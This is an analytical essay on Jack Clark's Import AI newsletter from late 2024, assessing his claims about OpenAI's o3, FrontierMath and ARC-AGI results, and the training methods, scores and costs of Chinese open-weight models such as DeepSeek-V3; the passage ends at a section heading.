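# Jack Clark's Import AI, October to December 2024: o3, DeepSeek-V3 and Chinese open models

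## What was Import AI, and what did it cover in late 2024?

Import AI is a roughly weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to its *About* page, it has 70,000 readers. Clark published ten issues between October and December 2024. His two large claims in them were that o3, a model OpenAI announced in December, showed that AI progress was speeding up, and that Chinese developers lacked little but computing power. DeepSeek, one of those developers, released its V3 model on 26 December, three days after the quarter's last issue, so Clark's remarks on it date from January 2025.

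### Clark and his interests

Clark says he was once "the world's only neural network reporter", at Bloomberg. Before that he covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers) for The Register, a technology news site. He then became policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. He also sat on the US government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. He says he writes the newsletter to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people.

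Anthropic sells the Claude language models and competes with OpenAI and DeepSeek. It has also argued for US export controls on AI chips. This matters most for Clark's claim about China, because those controls look well targeted if computing power is the one thing Chinese companies lack. His praise of o3 looks more disinterested because o3 is a rival's product, but a company that builds frontier models (the most capable of their time) also gains when governments and investors believe that progress is fast.

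He discloses some of these ties. He tends to mention it when a researcher whose work he covers has since joined Anthropic. But in *Import AI 393* he likened DeepSeek's talent and output to those of "major AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic" without adding that Anthropic was his own company.

### How an issue works

An issue from this period has between two and six items. In each, Clark explains who made a new paper, product or policy, how it works and how well it did, quoting a good deal. Most items then have a paragraph headed "Why this matters", in which he gives his own view. In *Import AI 386*, for instance, Clark (2024) described a number format that Huawei had designed for training AI more cheaply, and in the closing paragraph took it as a sign that Chinese companies were working to make every layer of their technology independent.

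Clark sometimes disagrees with the researchers he summarises. Apple's researchers took GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, and turned the questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered versions. When they added irrelevant details, scores fell by up to 65%, and they questioned whether language models reason at all. In *Import AI 387*, Clark noted that the large proprietary models' scores fell least, which he called "a very optimistic sign" that the biggest models had some crude ability to reason. His reading fits the results, but the model least affected by the irrelevant details, OpenAI's o1-preview, had also been trained in a new way, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training method.

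The weekly schedule leads to some mistakes. In the next issue, an item on a set of olympiad maths problems ends by referring readers to an unrelated paper about positional encodings. Clark's summaries are a good guide to what was new, but it is worth checking a figure against the paper before relying on it.

Issues end with a very short science fiction story, usually under the heading "Tech Tales", and a note on what inspired it. Four of the ten stories from this quarter refer to the "Sentience Accords", an imagined future agreement on the treatment of conscious machines. In one story, a working group sorts AI systems into five levels of consciousness and bans the release of any at the fifth. Clark never explains the accords, and a reader asked what they were in a comment on the Substack copy of no. 389.

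### The state of AI in autumn 2024

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters are numbers that store what it has learned, and training adjusts them. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters. Developers start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text from a very large dataset but has had no further training for reasoning or conversation. They measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations. In *Import AI 391*, Clark put many Western frontier models at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

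For several years, the dependable way to get a better model had been to increase that number. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which is a language model that learns through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. (Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.) Writing the chain uses *test-time compute*, the computing power used to answer a question rather than to train the model. This greatly improved results on problems that need many steps. On Omni-Math, a Chinese team's set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, Clark reported 52.5% for o1-preview and 60.5% for its smaller sibling o1-mini, against 26% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November, the press began reporting that scaling had "hit a wall", meaning that making base models bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had. Clark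 responded to those reports in the last issue of the year, when he covered o3.

Two more terms come up mainly in connection with China. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. The term is narrower than "open source", and Clark complained in a footnote that Meta blurred the two in its publicity. A *mixture-of-experts model* uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each piece of text, so it takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests. Hunyuan-Large, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active.

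*Export controls* here means the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers who lack enough chips in one place may be able to use *distributed training*, which means training one model on computers in several distant places joined by ordinary network links. The computers must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave chips idle. In the autumn of 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. According to *Import AI 393*, the training run used 36.2% of the chips' theoretical speed with machines spread around the world, compared with 43% for a baseline with no communication between sites.

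### The ten issues

*Import AI 385* (Clark, 2024), the last issue of the previous quarter, came out on 16 September. No. 386, the first of this quarter, followed on 7 October. Clark then missed only two weeks before Christmas, those of 25 November and 16 December. The dates below come from his website.

- **7 October,** *Import AI 386*: Google's use of AI to lay out its own AI chips; Emu3, a Chinese model for text, images and video; Huawei's number format; Meta's Llama 3.2 models.
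- **14 October,** *Import AI 387*: Apple's altered maths problems; the launch of INTELLECT-1; Meta's video generator, Movie Gen.
- **21 October,** *Import AI 388*: lessons from 43 role-playing games about AI policy; Omni-Math.
- **29 October,** *Import AI 389*: people judging models by what they build in Minecraft; multilingual models from the Canadian company Cohere; Huawei's work on agents that operate phones; whether AI needs a regulator like the one for US drugs.
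- **4 November,** *Import AI 390*: a Google agent that found a software flaw; how few chips academics have; a language model tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments; a version of Minecraft that runs inside a neural network.
- **11 November,** *Import AI 391*: Hunyuan-Large; FrontierMath, a test made of very hard mathematics; what it would take for an AI system to be wise; the welfare of AI systems.
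- **18 November,** *Import AI 392*: Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba; household robots; a second bug-finding system; scaling laws for agents in a video game.
- **3 December,** *Import AI 393*: the completed INTELLECT-1; DeepSeek's founder on the chip embargo; a benchmark made of games, including the notoriously hard NetHack; the moral position of AI researchers.
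- **9 December,** *Import AI 394*: a standard knowledge test carefully translated so that it covers 42 languages; liability and insurance for AI; neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI safety; $240 million from the Canadian government for Cohere; money for the chip start-up Tenstorrent.
- **23 December,** *Import AI 395*: o3; the electricity that US data centres use; Microsoft's small model Phi-4; DeepMind's Genie 2, which turns a picture into a playable world; a method that cuts the data traffic in distributed training.

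### Policy games, software bugs and AI welfare

Much of this has little to do with o3 or China. For example, Clark wrote about Intelligence Rising, a game designed by Cambridge researchers in which players act as AI developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The researchers ran 43 games over four years and described the recurring patterns. Good endings almost always needed cooperation between companies or countries with strong reasons to compete. The best chances came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually signing treaties with strict verification. Even when the players had agreed to slow down until AGI was safe, and nobody had cheated, the ending usually depended on a roll of the dice. Clark wrote that the challenges matched what he had seen at both OpenAI and Anthropic.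 His testimony has some value, but the games themselves are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because players act out what they already expect companies and governments to do, under rules that the designers wrote, including the dice roll.

Clark concluded that a good outcome needs more coordination than the industry's present incentives reward. In other issues he looked at two proposals for changing those incentives, either of which would bind Anthropic. A group of legal and insurance researchers wanted compulsory insurance and strict liability for certain harms from AI, so that developers would pay even if they hadn't been careless. They argue that negligence law requires only reasonable care, which is too little when nobody knows how to make AI agents reliably do as intended. Product liability law doesn't help much either, because a claimant alleging a faulty design has to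 point to a safer one, and there isn't one yet. Clark wrote warmly about this proposal, saying that insurers would have to put a price on risks that policy debates leave vague. He was less enthusiastic about an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that decides which drugs may go on sale. The think tank AI Now had studied the agency and concluded that approval before sale was its most effective tool, but Clark wrote that he was "not sure if it's a good idea" for AI.

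Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google built to look for security flaws. It combines a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with software tools for common security tasks. In the autumn of 2024 it found an exploitable memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Flaws of this type let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Google reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of this type in widely used software. To Clark, the result showed that models are more capable than they look to people who use them without special tools.

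Two weeks later Clark described another case. The start-up XBOW had given its system the compiled code of Scoold, a question-and-answer site, with a one-line description, and told it to find a way to read files on the server. The system found a way past the login. Successes at two separate companies support Clark's point about tools as a claim about what is possible. It is unclear how often such systems succeed, because his accounts include no figures for failed searches or false alarms.

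During the quarter, Clark covered *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report by researchers from several universities and Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In Clark's summary, the report offers two routes to that conclusion, each combining a moral premise with a factual one. The first is that consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, and that certain computational features are enough for consciousness and will exist in some AI systems in the near future. The second replaces consciousness with the ability to plan, reason and choose actions in a sufficiently robust way. The report claims only that the chance of these premises being true is too large to ignore. It concludes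 that AI companies should acknowledge the issue, develop ways to assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

The report's conclusion is hard to refute because it is so modest. Someone who thinks that no computation could ever produce consciousness can reject the argument from consciousness, but still has to explain why agency without consciousness would not matter morally. Many people would say that a thing with no experiences cannot be wronged, which seems to me the natural objection. Clark went further than the report. He suggested that general intelligence brings agency, that agency brings awareness of one's situation, and that this awareness implies a separation between "I" and the world, so consciousness might be a "natural dividend" of building smarter systems. Each step is disputable, especially the last, since a chess program can represent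 its own position without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. Clark added that one of the report's authors had recently joined Anthropic to work on the question.

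## Why did Clark say o3 meant faster progress in 2025?

Clark expected faster progress because o3 showed large gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and he thought these would add to the gains from bigger base models. He had been following reasoning models' growing lead over other models since October, when he began covering a series of new maths tests.

### The maths tests of autumn 2024

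Clark took Apple's altered school maths problems as evidence that larger models overfit less, or depend less on having seen particular questions in training. Apple's results support him only in part. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set, which would make sense if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, a large model. But it was also negligible for Llama3-8b, which has only 8 billion parameters, and bigger for Gemma2-9b, which is almost the same size, so the difference between those two must come from something other than size, possibly their training data.

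The researchers also stressed how much a model's score varied between sets of questions. Gemma2-9b's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Luck could explain much of this. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its scores across fifty sets of 100 questions will typically range from about 77% to 93%. A review of the paper's statistics, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, also found gaps in the analysis. But the largest drops in score caused by irrelevant details were too big to be luck.

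On Omni-Math, the olympiad test, OpenAI's two reasoning models were far ahead of the rest, and the smaller of the two scored higher. The training method therefore seems to have mattered more than size here. Clark expected newer models of this kind to do substantially better, and wondered whether the best would score 90% or closer to 70% a year later. He also noted that most people could no longer judge such a test for themselves.

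In November, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a much harder mathematics test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with about 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about 2% of them, even though they could run Python code as they worked. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest prizes in mathematics), expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Tao and another mathematician suggested that experts working with AI might solve them within about three years, well before any AI could alone. Clark predicted that an AI system working on its own would score 80% by 2028.

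### The argument from o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, less than six weeks after that prediction. In Import AI 395, Clark listed four results:

- 88% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Notes that the programmer Simon Willison took during the announcement put o1 at 78%.
- 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%.
- A rating of 2727 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, which would make o3 the 175th best competitor.
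- A better score than paid online workers on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

Clark argued that o3 had got these results by scaling up reinforcement learning and test-time compute on top of an already strong base model. Developers could still train better base models, and if they did both, he expected the gains to add up and bring more progress in 2025 than in 2024. He quoted Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who noted that the step from o1 to o3 had taken three months, while new base models had arrived every one to two years.

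Clark conceded that press reports of a "wall" were true of base models in a narrow sense. But he thought scaling was continuing if you also counted the computing power models use after training, and that "if anything the curve has steepened".

The scores are good evidence that the new method worked, but weaker evidence that its gains would add to those from better base models, because OpenAI hadn't published how o3 worked or what base model it used. Testing this would require applying the same reinforcement learning to a weaker and a stronger base model and comparing the improvements. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google had all shown similar reasoning models by then, which helped Clark's case because it meant progress didn't depend on one company's secret.

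François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, was just as impressed but drew nearly the opposite lesson about scaling. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he noted that GPT-4o scored only 5% on the puzzles after four years of bigger models, and wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores small programs learned from human text. It can fetch and run one, but it can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He guessed that o3 builds a new program as it works by searching through many possible chains of thought, with another model judging which look promising.

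Clark called o3's approach a new kind of scaling, while Chollet saw it as a new idea. The difference matters for a forecast because a company can't plan to have another good idea the way it can plan to spend ten times more on computing next year.

### How much did the extra computing power buy?

Clark's one important caveat was that o3's costs are harder to predict than an ordinary model's. Developers could roughly estimate what an ordinary model's answer would cost from the size of the model and the length of the text, but with o3 some problems benefit from far more thinking than others. He noted that the best version of o3 had used about 170 times more compute than the cheaper one. ARC Prize's figures for 100 semi-private puzzles let readers calculate how much the extra compute improved o3's score.

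| | Low compute | High compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples (attempts per puzzle) | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens, all puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize put the difference in compute at a factor of 172, which is about 2.24 tenfold increases. The score rose by 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase.

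Two scores are too few to predict how o3 would do with more compute, because many curves fit two points. If the score rises by 5.3 points with every tenfold increase, then a hundred times more compute would take o3 to 98%, and a thousand times more would take it to 103%, which is impossible. If each tenfold increase instead removes about 26% of the remaining errors, which fits both scores equally well, a thousand times more compute would give only 95%. o3 may also have stopped improving long before the 1,024th attempt. And with only 100 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points.

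These figures can't support Clark's remark about a steeper curve, because that would take several data points for o3 and several for an earlier model. They also come from giving a finished model extra attempts, so they don't show how much additional reinforcement learning would improve it.

### Objections to the scores

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the o3 released in April 2025 scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test, against the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said on the day of the announcement that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", but Clark gave his readers the 25% without mentioning the conditions. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound, which matched what Epoch AI later found. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI attributed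 the gap to having optimised the released model for cost, speed and everyday use. Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems in the meantime.

The pattern was the same on ARC-AGI. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December version and had less test-time compute. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't measure how much that helped because it had no version without that training. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, the released o3 scored below 3%.

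This is a serious objection to treating the December scores as a description of a product, but it weakens the forecast less. The forecast only required the rest of the field to catch up with the prototype quickly, which happened on FrontierMath. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives Epoch AI's results as of September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 24.83%, so a model on general sale had roughly matched o3's announced score within nine months. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle test, in ARC Prize's own assessment with an especially powerful set-up.

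A different worry is that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all of them except a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI disclosed the partnership when OpenAI announced o3 but explained OpenAI's access only afterwards, so Clark could have mentioned the partnership but not the access.

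According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether it kept the agreement. The released o3 scored 10%, which is some evidence that OpenAI did, since a model that had learned the answers should have scored higher. However, the released o3 was not the model OpenAI tested in December. Access can also help a developer without training on the problems, because it can run the test repeatedly and pick whichever version of a model scores best.

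o3 was also expensive. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and o3 cost around five times as much at its low setting and 900 times as much at its high one. These costs are estimates based on list prices, and they have changed a lot. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave a launch-day figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. By the following March, Data Phoenix was reporting about $200 a puzzle at the same setting, because ARC Prize had switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. Chollet expected costs to fall quickly enough for such models to compete with human work fairly soon. If he was right, the price was a poor reason to expect slow progress in 2025, even though it was a reason not to use o3 for puzzles in December 2024.

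### Electricity

Clark also thought that competition in AI, which had once depended on clever algorithms and then on computing power, would next depend on electricity. In the same issue he covered a report from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, which found that data centres used 1.9% of the country's electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. The researchers forecast a share of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. Models like o3 would add to the demand because they need data centres for answering questions as well as for training.

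Clark summed up the forecast as "many gigawatts of baseload", which overstates it a little. The report assumes that data centres run at half their capacity on average, so its range of 74 to 132 gigawatts would mean a steady draw of 37 to 66 gigawatts.

It is too early to judge a forecast for 2028, but construction has been very fast. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and investment in AI infrastructure made up about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Electricity use has probably grown more slowly than computing capacity, since newer chips do more work per watt. It is unclear how much of the growth is due to reasoning models.

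### Was 2025 faster than 2024?

Progress in 2025 was fast, but whether it was faster than in 2024 depends on the measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, that length rose from between five and ten minutes at the end of 2023 to about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, and then to nearly five hours in November 2025. That is a four- to eightfold rise in 2024 and about a sevenfold rise in 2025. The last estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. I don't think these estimates show a clear acceleration between the two years.

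The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows an acceleration that began before o3. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This change came about five months before o1-preview and eight months before o3. The earlier period looks slow partly because GPT-4 stayed in first place for so long, a record according to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*.

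The FrontierMath results support Clark's prediction better, since the best score in Epoch AI's tests rose from about 2% in November 2024 to almost 25% in September 2025. But one would expect reinforcement learning to help most in maths, because a computer can check the answers. On balance, Clark was right to reject the idea that AI progress had stalled. His more specific claim, that progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024, is plausible but hard to confirm, because the speed-up had probably begun before he wrote.

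### When did AI pass 80% on FrontierMath?

Clark's other forecast came true about eighteen months early. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI published results for a corrected version of the test, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, the base set that Clark had been writing about. An older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, also passes the mark, with 82.46% in Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The rules meet his condition that the AI work alone, because the model can reason, run Python and submit one answer without human help. The forecast doesn't apply to Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025 and that AI had nearly solved by September 2026.

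Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that it had addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. Scores rose across the board, so some right answers had previously been marked wrong. Before the audit, Epoch AI had found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, allowed for errors in 10%, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. Many of those may have had wrong answers on file. For the same reason, o3's original score of 25% may have been too low, and probably no model could have reached 80% on the uncorrected test.

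For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* found that teams of people scored roughly 20% to 30% in a competition with a somewhat different mix of problems. Clark had asked whether an AI that reached 80% would count as AGI, or whether the score would only show that something else was missing. A month after Fable 5's score, Epoch AI reported that models struggled to learn from experience in its new test based on a complex board game, which may be one such missing ability.

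## How good were the Chinese open-weight models, and what did they take to train?

On most of their developers' tests, the best Chinese open-weight models of late 2024 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest American open-weight model, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. DeepSeek-V3 also came close to GPT-4o, but outside comparisons suggest it was still seven to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

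### Hunyuan-Large

Clark opened his item on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large by suggesting that the world's best open-weight model might now be Chinese. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, made up partly of sub-networks called experts that each handle some of the text. Every token goes through one shared expert and one of 16 specialised experts. When too many tokens are assigned to the same expert, developers often discard the surplus, but Tencent randomly reassigned it to other experts with spare capacity.

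*Hunyuan-Large* (2024) explains how Tencent's researchers chose the model's size. They trained small models with between 10 million and 1 billion active parameters, found the best size for each amount of computation, and extended the trend to a much larger amount. The trend predicted that about 58 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens would be best. They chose 52 billion and 7 trillion, because performance hardly changes near the best point. Nearly 1.5 trillion of the tokens were synthetic. Language models wrote questions and answers, with an emphasis on subjects such as maths and programming, and another model helped filter out the bad ones.

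The chat version of Hunyuan-Large scored 89.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, against 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 77.4% against Llama's 73.8%. Clark noted that Llama did better on a couple of harder tests, but he didn't mention its biggest lead, which was on the science test GPQA, where Llama scored 51.1% and Hunyuan-Large 42.4%.

Clark warned, without giving examples, that Chinese labs "have sometimes been known to juice their evals", so a model can look good on paper but turn out to be terrible. He thought this model was genuine because the paper reported enough measurements.

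Two companies can also test the same model and get different scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Tencent listed Llama's base model at 61.6%, while DeepSeek's in-house test gave it 52.8%. Tencent's own base model, Hunyuan-Large, scored 60.2%, slightly below Tencent's figure for Llama but well above DeepSeek's. Tencent's approach was fairer to its rivals, since it used the best result it could find or reproduce for each of them. Because scores can vary this much between testers, a lead of two or three points in a developer's own table doesn't mean much.

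### Qwen2.5-Coder and R1-Lite-Preview

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder came in six sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, all active. Clark attributed its quality to its training data. To make Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba took its general model, Qwen2.5, which it had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and trained it on 5.5 trillion more, most of them code. Clark thought the total, about 23 trillion, was the largest any developer had disclosed for a single language model.

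The model probably saw about a trillion of those tokens twice, because a fifth of the main coding dataset was ordinary text from Qwen2.5's own training data, according to Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*. They had tried three mixtures on a smaller version of the model. A mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% maths had an average score of 55.0, compared with 31.3 for code alone. The whole gain came from maths and general knowledge, and the coding scores fell by up to two points.

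According to Import AI, the Qwen models approached and sometimes beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 models. This is fair for Claude but overstates how they compared with o1. Qwen2.5-Coder narrowly beat o1-preview on the full version of BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, by 49.6% to 49.3%. On LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems from programming competitions, it scored 31.4%, about level with Claude's 31.6% but far below o1-preview's 43.1% and o1-mini's 60.0%. LiveCodeBench is the better guide because the model is less likely to have seen the answers. Its problems dated from July to September 2024, and Alibaba took its public code from repositories created before February 2024.

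Clark thought the scores were probably genuine because people in the West were using Qwen models too, and one had 26.5 million downloads. But that was a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, so its popularity is only weak evidence about a coding model twenty times its size.

In December Clark credited DeepSeek as the first company to "publicly match" OpenAI's o1, with a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview. Import AI gave no scores, so it isn't clear whether he meant that DeepSeek had matched o1's results or only its method. The newsletter also didn't mention a release of the weights.

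In October, Clark covered Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that converts text, images and video into tokens and learns only to predict the next one. He admired its simplicity and expected the same approach to be used for other kinds of data.

### How DeepSeek-V3 worked

None of the quarter's issues covered DeepSeek-V3. In *Import AI 397* (27 January 2025), Clark described it as the "very powerful exciting model" from which DeepSeek had made its full reasoning model, R1.

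V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Most of its layers contain one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 specialised experts, eight of which process each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways to make such a large model cheap to train and run.

The first problem was keeping all the experts busy. If a few of them get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the rest stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead scores each expert on how well it suits a token, adds a small adjustment, and picks the experts with the highest totals. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts are chosen, but not how much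 their outputs count.

V3 also compresses its attention memory. A language model writes each token using stored information about earlier ones, which its attention heads process in parallel. Each head in each layer normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. V3 has 128 heads per layer and each list has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 more for the token's position, for a total of 576, or less than 2% as many. Tencent cut the same memory by about 95% in Hunyuan-Large by making groups of heads and pairs of layers share their keys and values.

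DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number can ruin the precision of all the others on the same scale. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group, and kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

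Huawei designed HiFloat8, the number format Clark covered in October, for the same purpose. Clark thought its results were modest but worth having, because a gain of a few per cent saves millions of dollars on a billion-dollar training run. V3 is good evidence that 8-bit training works at a large scale, but not that Huawei's format does, since DeepSeek used a different one on Nvidia chips.

Those chips were 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The model's experts were spread across different machines, and moving data between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek had each chip exchange data for one batch of text while processing another, and sent each token to at most four machines.

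V3 is open-weight, but it isn't easy to run. DeepSeek's system used at least 32 chips to process prompts and 320 to generate answers, and the company conceded that this could be a burden for small teams.

### V3's scores

DeepSeek compared V3's chat version with the leading models of the time. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
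| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |

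V3 beat Llama on all six benchmarks. It was far ahead of the other models in maths, but behind Claude in science and software engineering, and behind both closed models on factual questions in English. DeepSeek attributed the last result to devoting more of the training to Chinese knowledge.

In the last stage of V3's training, DeepSeek used worked solutions written by an internal R1 model. When it tried this on V3's predecessor, the MATH-500 score rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average answer became nearly twice as long. V3 was partly trained to imitate a reasoning model, which probably explains much of its lead over GPT-4o and Claude in maths. The comparison also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, although DeepSeek had tested newer versions for another part of the same report.

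### Computing power

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Clark says Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which allows a comparison.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
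| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunyuan-Large | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, largest version | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Clark correctly estimated that Hunyuan-Large took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Tencent's researchers derived a more exact formula for their kind of model, which replaces the 6 with 9.59 and adds a small term. It gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still only a tenth of Llama's total.

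Qwen2.5-Coder has by far the fewest parameters of the three Chinese models, but it took the most computation because Alibaba trained it on so much text. The other two took less computation than Llama mainly because of their mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses.

### What does the $5.6 million cover?

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and the final training took 5,000.

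The number of hours is believable. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip must manage about 340 trillion a second, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. But the $5.6 million is the price of one successful run, and DeepSeek said plainly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out:

- staff, and the work of collecting and cleaning the data;
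- the cost of buying a cluster, which is far more than two months' rent;
- almost certainly, the training of the R1 model that wrote some of V3's data, since 5,000 chip-hours would be too few;
- running the model for users afterwards.

Part of the missing research cost can be estimated, because DeepSeek gives the sizes of eight models it trained to test two design choices. By the same rule of thumb, training all eight took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the total for V3. This is a minimum for the research, because developers rarely publish all their experiments.

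### Did the scores hold up?

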